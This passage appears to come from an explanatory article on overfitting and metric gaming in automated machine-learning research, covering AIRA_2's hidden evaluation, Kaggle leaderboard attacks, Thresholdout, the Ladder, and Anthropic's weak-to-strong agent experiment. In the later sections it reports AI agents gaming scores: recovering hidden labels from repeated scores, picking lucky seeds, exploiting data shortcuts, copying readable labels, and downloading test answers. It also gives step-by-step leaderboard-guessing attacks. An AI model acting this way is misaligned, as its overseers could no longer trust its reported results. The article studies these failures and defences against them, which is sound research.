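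An accuracy of 74% is too low for an editor to act on. The auditor caught 78% of the faulty projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given fault, a thousand papers would produce about 78 correct flags and 270 false ones. A stronger model would probably do better. Some of the planted leaks copied the whole test set into the training data, and subtler ones may be harder to find. An audit also can't detect anything the system didn't log.

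### When a search relies on self-reported scores

A wrong score does more damage in a long search, because the system builds new candidates on the ones that scored best. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, studied this at Meta with agents that entered 22 past Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Each candidate was a script that trained a model and estimated its quality by five-fold cross-validation, which divides the training data into five parts and tests on each part a model trained on the other four. The script printed the score, and GPT-4o read it from the output.

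For AIDE, an earlier agent that always builds on its current best candidate, these scores kept improving for 24 hours. But the share of medals it would have won on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues concluded that overfitting might be a fundamental limit on such agents, though their own agents kept improving in runs of up to five days.

To find where medals were being lost, the researchers also let the search use test scores throughout, which raised the share of medals by 9.4 to 16.6 percentage points, depending on the search method. Most of this gain came from the choice of which solution to submit, because the agents had often found a better one than they submitted. Using test scores for that choice alone added the 9 to 13 points that AIRA_2's developers later cited. It produced the whole gain for the two methods that explored more widely and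 over 60% of it for the two greedy ones.

### Hidden Consistent Evaluation

AIRA_2, Meta's successor to these agents, takes the scoring out of their hands. Its developers call the procedure Hidden Consistent Evaluation. It works as follows:

1. Before the search starts, the developers divide each competition's labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for the search split and 10% for the selection split. The division stays the same for the whole run.
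2. The agents get the training data with its labels. They never see the labels of the other two parts.
3. When an agent finishes a candidate, a separate container (an isolated software environment) scores it on the search split. This score guides the rest of the search.
4. At the end, the system submits the candidate with the best score on the selection split, which has played no part in the search.
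5. The competition's own test data gives the final result.

The price is that the agents train on a fifth less data.

One of the developers' examples shows why an outside scorer helps even when the agents are honest. The competition was to predict which of two chatbot answers a person would prefer, or whether the person would call it a tie. An agent's script stored the true outcomes as text, but the scoring function needed the numbers 0, 1 and 2, so it returned an error of exactly zero whatever the model predicted. A search that relied on this score would have kept an unremarkable model to the end, because no other model could score better.

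The developers tested the procedure on 30 competitions by removing it and letting the agents validate their own work, as the earlier agents had. The table gives the mean percentile rank, the percentage of human entries that the agent beat.

| | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Hidden Consistent Evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Without it | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Difference | 16.5 | 15.0 | 19.7 |

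The differences don't match the paper's text, which gives gains of 13.0 points at 24 hours and 18.4 at 72. The paper doesn't explain this, but an uneven number of runs may be the cause. The full system's medal rates are all multiples of 1/90, which fits three runs on each of 30 competitions. The medal rates without the procedure fit 101 runs. Some competitions must then have had more runs than others, and an average over runs would differ from an average over competitions. The gain is large whichever figures are right. Each mean has a standard error of about 4 points, so each difference has a standard error of about 5.5.

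Performance without the procedure hardly declines in the table, although the paper describes it as peaking early and then degrading. The fall from 56.8 to 56.3 is well within the noise, and the share of runs that won a medal rose slightly, from 46.5% to 47.5%. The procedure appears to remedy stagnation rather than decline.

### Noise or memorised data

There are two possible explanations when a search's own scores improve but its test results don't. The candidates may have overfitted the particular validation examples, a risk that theory predicts when the same examples are reused adaptively. Or the scores may be too noisy to show which candidates are better, so the search keeps selecting candidates that scored well by luck. AIRA_2 favours the second explanation, attributing the gap to lucky splits and faulty evaluation code rather than memorised data.

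The email example from the introduction shows how much noise an inconsistent procedure can add. Suppose the agent tests each variant on a fresh batch of 500 emails and two variants both have a true accuracy of 80%. The difference between their scores has a standard error of

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 percentage points.

If the agent tests both on the same 500 emails, only the emails on which one is right and the other wrong can separate them. Two variants that differ by a small edit might disagree in this way on 3% of emails, and then the standard error is

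√(0.03 / 500) ≈ 0.8 points.

An improvement of one point, which fresh batches would bury, then has a fair chance of showing up.

The developers' evidence for noise comes from the runs with the procedure in place. They compared choosing the final submission by its score on the search split with choosing it by its score on the selection split. Test results kept improving under both rules, and the difference between the rules was marginal. The best possible choice, made with the test scores themselves, was only about four percentile points better. If the candidates had been fitting the search split, choosing by search scores should have given worse and worse test results.

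This is good evidence that the search did not badly overfit a fixed split with hidden labels. It is weaker evidence about the earlier agents, because removing the procedure lets the agents read their validation labels, lets the split differ between candidates, and leaves the scoring to the agents' own code. Any of these changes could account for the 15 points. The earlier agents could have fitted the labels they could read, which AIRA_2's agents could not do because their labels were hidden. To separate the causes, the developers would have needed some runs with a fixed split and readable labels, and others with a changing split and hidden labels.

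The comparison also tests only the ranking of candidates. If every late candidate overfitted the search split to the same degree, all their scores would be too high by the same amount, and the same candidate would still rank first on both splits. Detecting inflated scores requires comparing each candidate's score on the search split with its score on fresh data.

A later experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of consistent scoring. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) let agents score themselves on competitions from MLE-bench. Agents that worked in one continuous 24-hour session chose submissions 1.9 percentile points below the best they had made. The gap was 6.8 points when agents worked in separate shorter sessions, each starting from scratch. Neither setup hid the validation labels or used external scoring, so those measures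 can't explain the difference. Brilliantov et al. presume that a single session reuses the same validation code, which makes its scores comparable.

They didn't test that presumption, and there may be another reason. Submissions from one session are probably more alike than submissions from several, so a bad choice among them matters less. Another of their results fits the noise explanation less well. On a smaller set of 14 competitions, the gap was 2.8 points for one session and 4.0 for three in parallel. It grew to 9.7 when the three agents could also send each other messages, although messages ought to make their validation methods more alike, if anything.

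Noise can produce gaps of this kind without any change in the scorer. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) examines GEPA, a program that improves a language model's prompts by rewriting them and keeping the versions that score well. With 16 validation examples, GEPA reported gains of 25.0 points, or four more right answers, on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9.

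A formula based on selection from noise roughly predicted the size of these exaggerations, but the large ones were 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction. According to the paper, this is because GEPA also uses the validation scores to decide which prompts to build on, so the candidates partly result from luck. The larger validation set made the reported gains more accurate but did not improve the prompts. Scoring on 256 examples used so much of a fixed budget that GEPA could try only 9 prompts, compared with 91 when scoring on 16 examples.

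An agent can overfit even when the scorer is fixed. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 tasks from its results on 32 of them. The agent had results from six models, and after each attempt it received only the average error when the method predicted each model's score using data from the other five. Over 34 attempts, this error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

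This is close to the comparison missing from the AIRA_2 study, since the scoring was consistent and the agent could read the data. But six models is a very small sample, and a competition with thousands of labelled examples is much harder to overfit. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* reports only small gaps between scores on validation data and fresh data across eight datasets. For searches of a few days on data of that size, noise is the more likely cause. AIRA_2's developers expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power.

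Hiding the labels also doesn't help if an agent can get them elsewhere. The developers ran the same system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the solutions and found that only 6 of the 11 were clean. On a set of questions about financial reports, in one run the system downloaded the original dataset from the internet, built a table of the test questions with their answers, and scored a perfect 1.0. The best published score was 0.78.

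## Prediction contests with visible scores and hidden labels

A system that can't download the answers may still be able to extract them from its scores. This problem arose in prediction contests long before it arose with AI agents. Theorists have worked out how much a contestant can gain this way and how an organiser can limit the damage. The damage in real contests has been much smaller than the theory allows.

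On Kaggle, organisers publish training examples with labels and test examples without them. Contestants submit predicted labels for the whole test set, which Kaggle has randomly divided into a public and a private part. Contestants don't know which examples are in which part. The ranking shown during the contest, called the public leaderboard, uses only the public part, and the private part determines the winner. In Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest, for example, 3,600 of the 12,000 test examples were public and 8,400 were private.

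The public part serves as a search split and the private part as a final test split. Overfitting the public part wins no prize, but it can mislead anyone who trusts the public ranking. In a contest to find signs of the Higgs boson in particle-physics data, which attracted almost 2,000 participants, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. According to *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020), the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve its public score. Its results peaked sharply on the public data but not on the private data.

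### Climbing a leaderboard with random guesses

A contestant can climb a public leaderboard without looking at the data at all. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe such an attack, and Hardt later published code for a slightly stronger version. Suppose the public part has n examples with yes-or-no labels. The contestant then:

1. submits k lists of labels chosen by coin flips and notes each score;
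2. reverses every label in the lists that scored below half, so that a list with 49.3% correct becomes one with 50.7% correct;
3. takes a majority vote of the k lists on each example and submits the result.

The score of a random list varies around 1/2 with a standard error of 1/(2√n). After the reversals, every list is right at least half the time. A bell curve lies on average about 0.8 standard errors from its centre, so the average list is now right on a share of

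1/2 + 0.4/√n

of the public examples. With n = 10,000 this is 50.4%. If k = 1,000, each example gets 1,000 votes, of which 504 are correct on average, with a standard deviation of √1,000 / 2 ≈ 15.8. The correct answer's expected lead over an even split is 4 votes, or a quarter of a standard deviation, and that is enough for the majority to be right about 60% of the time. As long as k is well below n, the visible score is approximately

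1/2 + (1/π) × √(k/n).

On the private part the votes are still random guesses, so the true accuracy stays at 50%. A contestant who kept only the best of the thousand random lists would get a public score of only about 51.6%. The other eight points come from combining the information in all the scores. Blum and Hardt's original version discards the lists that score below 50% instead of reversing them, which would give about 57% here.

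Kaggle defends against this attack by rounding scores and limiting how often a team can submit. Rounding does little, because Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if every score is off by as much as 1/√n, which is one percentage point in this example. If Kaggle published only whole percentages, about a third of the random lists would still get a score other than 50%, and the contestant could use those.

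### Baidu's extra submissions

Submission limits work better. ImageNet's annual contest allowed two submissions a week to its test server, so a thousand random lists would have taken almost ten years. But a limit per account doesn't restrict a team with many accounts. In a notice to contestants, ImageNet (2015) reported that a team from Baidu, the Chinese search company, had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the rule allowed about 48 submissions. The team made more than 40 of them in five days in March.

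The organisers said the team had an advantage because it could pick the best of many nearly identical solutions (lottery-farming) and use test results to decide which methods to develop (adaptive reuse). The BBC's *Chinese search giant Baidu disqualified from AI test* gives Baidu's error rate as 4.58%, against 4.8% and 4.94% for its two closest rivals. ImageNet's test set had 100,000 images, so the standard error of Baidu's rate is about 0.07 points. Even if Baidu had submitted 200 equally good and independent solutions, the luckiest would have looked only about 0.18 points better than it was, and near-copies would have gained less. Luck alone therefore probably does not explain the 0.22-point lead. The published figures do not show how much adaptive reuse added.

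The organisers declared the results not directly comparable with other teams' and asked Baidu to stay away for 12 months. The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Stephen Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that Baidu then dismissed a member of the team, after an inquiry found that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit.

### Thresholdout

An organiser can also reduce how much each answer reveals, which matters more when there is no limit on submissions, as in Anthropic's experiment in the next section. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, let an analyst see the training data in full but use the held-out data only through a program called Thresholdout. The organiser chooses a threshold, an amount of noise and a budget B. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the program follows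 these steps:

1. If the budget has run out, it gives no answer.
2. It computes the model's accuracy on the training data and on the held-out data.
3. If the two differ by no more than the threshold plus some random noise, it returns the training accuracy.
4. Otherwise, it returns the held-out accuracy plus random noise, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 4 points and a model gets 80% of the held-out examples right. If its training accuracy is 82%, the analyst will usually get 82% back and learn only that the two figures roughly agree. If its training accuracy is 95%, the analyst will get a number near 80%, with noise that conceals the effect of any single example. Adding noise for this purpose is a technique from differential privacy, the study of how to publish statistics about a group without exposing any individual's record. If no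 single example has much influence on the answers, the analyst can't use the answers to fit a model to the quirks of the held-out examples.

The guarantee covers m questions, each of which the analyst may choose in the light of all earlier answers. With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is within τ of the model's true accuracy, as long as fewer than B of the models have a training accuracy more than τ/2 away from the truth. The number of held-out examples this requires is of order

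(ln(m/β) / τ²) × min(B, √(B × ln(ln(m/β)/τ))).

The first factor is roughly what the analyst would need if all m models had been fixed in advance. The second accounts for choosing models adaptively, and it depends mainly on how many of them overfit. The total number of questions enters only through a logarithm.

The constants hidden in that formula are very large. With the constants used in the proof, answering 1,000 questions to within 5 points, with 95% confidence and a budget of 10, takes about 69 million held-out examples. Evaluating 1,000 models fixed in advance with the same accuracy and confidence takes about 2,100. Collecting 2,100 fresh examples for every question would take 2.1 million, so for these figures the guarantee requires more data than using a fresh set each time. It requires less only beyond about 30,000 questions. Dwork and colleagues write that the settings in the proof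 are not meant for direct use.

The Thresholdout experiment used much less noise than the proof requires. It had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random variables and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst looked for variables that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest training correlations into a classifier. On an ordinary held-out set, this classifier scored over 63%, because the same set had helped to choose the variables. With Thresholdout, the reported accuracy stayed close to 50%, with errors of up to about 4 points, the size of the threshold.

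A method that blocked every discovery would pass that test too, so the researchers repeated it with 20 variables that had a weak but real link to the label. A classifier using all 20 can reach about 61% accuracy. The analyst still found a good classifier with Thresholdout.

The method suits models whose training accuracy is close to their true accuracy. A neural network that has memorised its training data scores 100% on it, so almost every question about such a network would use up some of the budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the first estimate doesn't have to come from the training data. An organiser could use a second labelled set that the analyst can see, and use up budget only when the analyst has overfitted that set.

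### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's own remedy needs neither noise nor a training score. Their Ladder keeps one public score for each team and handles submissions as follows:

1. It scores the new submission on the hidden public labels.
2. If the result beats the team's public score by more than a fixed step, it rounds the result to a multiple of the step and publishes it.
3. Otherwise, it shows the old public score again.

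If the Ladder's step is one point and the public score is 80%, a submission that gets 80.6% and one that gets 60% both return 80%. Random lists soon stop beating the luckiest one so far, and after that their scores give almost no information about the labels. Blum and Hardt simulated the guessing attack on 4,000 public labels and adapted it to work better against the Ladder, but the public score still rose no further than the best random list would reach by luck.

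The Ladder guarantees that the public score stays close to the true score of the team's best submission so far. If the organiser chooses the step well, the error is at most of order

(log(kn) / n)^(1/3)

after k submissions, whatever strategy the team uses. The proof counts possible histories. If the step is η, the public score can rise only about 1/η times, so a short list of when it rose and to what value describes everything the team has learned. There are relatively few such lists, and therefore relatively few submissions that the team could ever arrive at. The usual statistics for models fixed in advance then apply to all of them at once. A smaller step makes the published scores finer but allows more histories, and the cube root comes from balancing the two.

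Halving the Ladder's error bound takes eight times as many examples, compared with four times for models fixed in advance. Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n). The Ladder's guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 10,000 examples and 1,000 submissions, even the best choice of step leaves a possible error of about 16 points at 95% confidence, which is more than the 10 points that random guessing gains with no protection. The simulation is better evidence than the bound that the method is useful.

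Teams also get less feedback, because the Ladder gives no score to submissions that fall short of a clear improvement, including honest ones that are slightly better. This restriction makes the guarantee possible. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can accurately answer many more than n² adaptively chosen questions, and the Ladder avoids this limit by not scoring every submission.

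For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a test of whether the new submission beats the old one by more than one standard error of the difference. They applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from Photo Quality Prediction. The rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's, with a few places swapped in the top ten. That contest had little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) found a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the public set is small. A later experiment with AI agents reduced the Ladder's feedback to a single bit.

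Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, found a way to keep getting feedback from the Ladder. It works if the contestant is sure of the labels of some easy examples:

1. The contestant first answers the easy examples wrongly on purpose and guesses at random on the hard ones.
2. The contestant resubmits the same guesses with more and more of the easy answers corrected, until the public score rises.
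3. Subtracting the easy answers from the new score gives the score of the guesses.
4. The contestant repeats this with new guesses until the easy answers run out, and then takes the majority vote.

Using the same idea, Hardt proved that if a leaderboard publishes nearly exact scores, its worst-case error can't shrink faster than about n^(−1/3). His improved version, the Shaky Ladder, adds noise to both the comparison and the published score. Its error shrinks like n^(−0.4), so halving the error takes about 5.7 times as much data instead of 8. In his simulations, noise with a standard deviation of 3/√n was enough to remove most of the majority vote's advantage. With 10,000 examples that is 3 points of noise, which would bring the 60% in the example above down to about 52%. It would also make a real gain of one point very hard to see.

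### New test sets for old benchmarks

These results concern contestants who use every means to exploit the scores. The rebuilt CIFAR-10 and ImageNet tests mentioned in the introduction show how ordinary researchers fared after tuning their models on the same images for almost ten years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) took 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 from the larger Tiny Images collection and 10,000 for ImageNet from the photo site Flickr, then tested models from the whole period.

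| Model | Original images | New images | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, an early neural network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 11.0 |
| CIFAR-10, the best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, the best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

The drops are far too large to be sampling error, which is about one point either way. But the newest models lost the least accuracy, when tuning to the old images should have made them lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old images went with 1.7 extra points on the new ones for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet.

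Recht and colleagues think the new images were slightly harder. To label ImageNet, paid workers had selected the photos in a grid that showed a given object. The team built three new test sets from the same pool of photos, varying only how often workers had selected the images. On the set with an average selection rate of 73%, models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original set. They scored 3.2 points lower at 85% and 2.1 points higher at 93%. All three sets had correct labels, so a small change in how researchers pick images can affect scores more than years of tuning.

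This doesn't fully explain the main result. Workers selected the original images 71% of the time, so by this measure the 73% set should have been no harder than the original. The study also can't rule out overfitting that inflated every model's score by about the same amount. Models with accuracies near 100% would pull further ahead of the others on a harder test even without overfitting, which could hide a mild effect that narrowed the gap.

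### Public and private scores on Kaggle

Kaggle contests offer a cleaner comparison because the public and private examples usually come from one random split and are equally hard. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions. They treated the private score as the measure of a submission's true quality, since contestants could not see it until the contest ended.

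In the 34 contests scored by accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly under two points, and either score was about equally likely to be higher. Five contests had larger gaps. In one, the split wasn't random, and the other four had very little test data. Of those four, one had only 90 public examples and another had data from only seven people.

Contestants in the TensorFlow Speech Recognition Challenge were far from the worst case. The top tenth of submissions tended to have slightly higher private scores than public ones. The contest had 24,263 submissions and only 3,171 public examples. If the labels had been yes-or-no, that many random lists of guesses would have been enough to push a public score to almost 99%. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth scored higher in public than in private, but only by about a point.

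A more sensitive test did find traces of overfitting. In most of the four largest accuracy contests, the gaps were larger than a random split should produce. They were most unusual among the top tenth of submissions and least unusual among each team's first submission, the pattern that adaptive reuse would create. But the test assumes a separate random split for every submission, and with hundreds of thousands of examples even a negligible gap is statistically significant. Roelofs and colleagues conclude that overfitting typically lowered accuracy by less than one point, and they suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

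*Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) is more pessimistic and describes public leaderboards as easy to overfit. Its main examples are recent contests and those with the largest average gaps. Roelofs and colleagues found that large gaps usually had causes other than overfitting, so these contests are weak evidence about Kaggle as a whole.

Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limits on reusing test data make results more reliable. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle limits submissions and its contestants know that only the private score wins the prize. An optimiser rewarded for its public score has no such reason to avoid overfitting to it. Some benchmarks also have far fewer examples per submission. By 2024, the organisers of the ARC Prize, a contest in solving abstract puzzles, had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks, according to *Revisiting the Task of Building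 Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026). The organisers acknowledged the risk of overfitting. With a hundred times as many scores as tasks, the √(k/n) formula gives no useful limit on the inflation.

### Why researchers overfit so little

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may be imitating the Ladder without knowing it. If they use the held-out data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the best one so far, and ignore small differences, they learn as little from it as they would from the Ladder's scores.

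Recht and colleagues also suggest that there may be too few genuinely different models for anyone to find one that fits the test set by chance. The guessing attack depends on being able to submit any list of labels, but a researcher submits a model's predictions, and nearly all models come from similar training methods applied to the same training data. The similarity that Mania and colleagues measured between ImageNet models supports this explanation, and Recht and colleagues noticed that the CIFAR-10 networks shared many errors too. They say that their own experiments give little reason to prefer either explanation.

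Both explanations depend on habits that an automated search may not have. Karpathy's autoresearch loop keeps any change that improves the score, however slightly. The agents in Oak's tennis loop added corrections that no standard training method would have produced, each for a single round of a single tournament.

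## Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment with unlimited submissions

In April 2026 Anthropic announced an experiment in which AI agents worked on an open problem in AI safety and could ask for a score as often as they liked. The agents, like Kaggle contestants, could not see the labels used to compute the score. They far outscored two human researchers, but they also gamed the score in ways the researchers had not predicted.

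### Learning from a weaker teacher

Developers train today's chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. That will work less well if AI systems become so capable that people can't tell their good answers from their bad ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this problem with a small model in the place of the human. They follow three steps:

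1. They train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels. The teacher then labels new examples and makes many mistakes.
2. They train a large model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could have done. Its accuracy is called the ceiling.

The student can overtake its teacher because a large model has already learned a great deal from its original training text. The teacher's labels only have to indicate which task it should perform. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes as

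PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the test examples right and the ceiling is 80%. A student that gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.75. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR. Here, each extra point of accuracy raises the PGR by 0.05.

When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model of about GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half the performance gap on language tasks. A method that reinforced GPT-4's own predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results were much worse for predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the kind of task Anthropic's agents worked on.

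### Nine agents and a remote scorer

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with four billion, small enough to train in under two hours. The researchers prepared three tasks, each with ordinary test data that resembled the training data and out-of-distribution test data that came from a different source or was harder.

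| Task | Training and ordinary test data | Out-of-distribution test data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat: which of two replies is better? | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Maths: is this answer correct? | Problems from DAPO-Math-17K | Problems from the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025 |
| Code: is this program correct? | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

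The agents searched for better methods on the chat task, which the researchers considered the hardest to game. The other two tasks were for testing whether those methods worked elsewhere.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated workspace) but shared findings and code with the others. The researchers gave each agent a deliberately vague starting direction, such as using tools for inspecting a model's internals. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

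The researchers removed all correct labels from the sandboxes. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) shows what can happen when a model has access to them. In one case, the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, could read the labels used for the public score in a task that involved recognising old Japanese characters. It copied them into its submission and got a public score of 1.00 and a private score of 0.00. When the prompt included a warning about a held-out test, the model decided not to train on the labels but still copied them.

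Anthropic's agents could still read the test examples, because they had to submit a prediction for each one. A remote server compared the predictions with the correct labels and returned the PGR. The scorer was therefore only partly hidden.

After five days and 800 agent-hours, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. The work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents were free to invent new methods, and they worked about seven times as many hours as two people would in seven eight-hour days. Anthropic suggests that the number of ideas may make up for an agent's weaker sense of which ones are promising.

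### How the test set became a validation set

The agents searched for and selected methods by their scores on the same test data that the researchers used to report the result. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set with an OOD split", where OOD stands for out-of-distribution. Out-of-distribution examples usually show how a finished method copes with unfamiliar data, but here the agents had already used them to choose methods.

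Burns and colleagues had also scored their methods against correct labels many times during development. But they kept their largest model, GPT-4, and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

Choosing by PGR is also a problem because weak-to-strong methods are meant for tasks where nobody can supply correct labels. An agent that tries a hundred variants and keeps the one with the highest PGR has used correct labels to choose it, even if every student learned only from the weak teacher. If the method needs such tuning to work, it will be of little use on tasks where nobody can calculate PGR.

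The human designers also selected the experimental setup based on earlier results. During development, agents made faster progress without a fixed workflow and with local copies of one another's findings, so the designers set up the main experiment that way. If those earlier runs used the same test data, the final score also benefits from the designers' choices.

### What the agents did to raise the score

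Some agents exploited patterns in the data. On the maths task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, the researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts by balancing correct and incorrect programs at every level of difficulty. They had also collected programs from several language models, so that the data would not reflect the style of just one. An agent worked out which programs came from the same model and which models were right more often. This shortcut was possible only because the programs came from more than one model.

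On the coding task, agents also wrote tests and ran them to see whether the programs worked. The resulting labels could be perfectly accurate, but running the code uses neither the teacher nor the student. This defeats the purpose of the experiment, which was to find out how much a student can learn from a teacher that makes mistakes. The same approach would work on new programs, so fresh test data would not expose this kind of gaming, and someone has to read the method to find it.

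Other agents picked lucky random seeds. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many different seeds, used the best-scoring model to train the next generation, and repeated the process. This goes further than keeping a lucky seed in autoresearch, because each selected model helps train the next generation. Part of a selected model's advantage may be real, since some seeds produce better models, but another researcher who ran the same method with new seeds could not expect the same result.

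Agents also recovered some of the hidden test labels from changes in the score. They estimated which five predictions were least certain and extracted the labels for those examples.

The gain from five labels is tiny. If the test set had 2,000 examples and the agent had been guessing on those five, knowing the answers would add 2.5 correct predictions on average. With the 20-point gap in the example above, that would raise PGR by about 0.006. Nothing in the setup limited the agents to five labels, which is the larger concern.

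The shortcuts and the code-running occurred on the maths and coding tasks, so they can't have inflated the 0.97, which comes from the chat task. Seed-picking and label recovery work on any task with two possible labels, including chat. Anthropic writes that it detected and disqualified entries such as those using the maths shortcut and the code-running. Seed-picking is harder to disqualify because there is no clear boundary between it and ordinary tuning.

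### Why an exact score gives away labels

An accuracy score depends on how many predictions match the hidden labels. Someone who knows the predictions therefore learns something about the labels from each score. PGR is accuracy on a different scale, so it reveals just as much if the server doesn't round it.

Hardt and Recht point out that the error rate on n examples can take at most n + 1 values, which limits how much each score can reveal. With 2,000 examples, one score can carry at most log₂(2,001) ≈ 11 bits, while 2,000 evenly balanced yes-or-no labels contain 2,000 bits. An agent would therefore need at least about 180 scores to be sure of determining every label, but with unlimited submissions it can get many more. Most scores reveal far less than 11 bits, because the agent can already predict roughly what they will be.

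Other scores can reveal even more. *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (2021) proves that log-loss, which also depends on how confident each prediction is, can reveal every label in a test set, even with some noise added. Removing the labels from the sandbox therefore doesn't protect them if the scores reveal them. A designer can give coarser feedback, as in a later experiment that returned a single bit, or withhold the test examples, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

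### Why submission caps did not help

Wen and colleagues report that limiting submissions suppressed the gaming only when the cap was extremely tight, around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical cap, the agents used their submissions more carefully but still gamed the metric in the same ways. The researchers give no scores for the capped runs, so a moderate cap may have reduced the gains from gaming without eliminating it.

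A cap on submissions can't do much about some of these tactics. An agent that runs programs to see whether they work needs no feedback, and one that suspects the most common maths answer is correct can confirm it with a single score. Picking seeds and recovering labels depend on repeated scores, but an agent can save its submissions for when they are most useful, as one agent did when it targeted only the five most uncertain examples.

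Tight caps on submissions can still change how agents search. *AutoMark* (2026) used agents to find better watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns that identify text as written by a language model. In one run, the first agent had 11 submissions and used 10 in about four hours on one scheme and its variants. With one submission left, the next eight agents built 15 new schemes and tested them locally before submitting again. In a second run, an agent with four submissions used them all on one scheme. Later agents had only one submission each, and all 12 of their submissions were different schemes.

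These are only two runs, and their agents could judge a scheme fairly well without the official scorer. All 15 unsubmitted schemes passed the official checks when the researchers tried them afterwards. An agent working on weak-to-strong training has no correct labels for local tests, so a tight cap on submissions would leave it with much less evidence for comparing methods. It would have to rely on the teacher's unreliable labels or on signals such as whether the student's answers contradict each other.

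### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

Results on new tasks are better evidence than the 0.97. The researchers took two methods that the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to maths and code. They let themselves tune settings but not add or remove parts of a method. Anthropic reports that the best method scored 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code, twice the human baseline. The other scored 0.75 on maths but did worse than the teacher on code.

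Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the second method's heavy reliance on the student's judgements before any training. The student was much worse at judging programs than maths, so the method had little reliable information to start from. This limitation would exist even if the chat scores were free of overfitting.

The score of 0.94 on maths is hard to explain by luck on the chat test set, because luck with one set of examples does not carry over to another. But there are only four results, from two methods on two tasks. If the researchers used the new test scores to tune the settings, those results are also a little too high.

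The production trial was less encouraging. The researchers applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the held-out result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic says this trial used the agents' "most effective method". According to the technical post, the researchers used a different method, which had scored 0.78 on the chat task.

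That method first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, using several differently worded prompts. It then estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples and combines the two sources into a probability for each label. The student trains on these probabilities, and its new predictions help revise them in a second round. In the production trial, the larger model's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that their way of asking for these preferences was too crude, since they tried only a forced choice between "A" and "B". The trial therefore does not support using the method in production, but it also does not test the method that scored 0.97.

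### Shortcuts that pass out-of-distribution tests

Wen and colleagues found that methods exploiting patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests. Data from a different source therefore did not expose these shortcuts, although it would expose the web-form shortcut in the email example.

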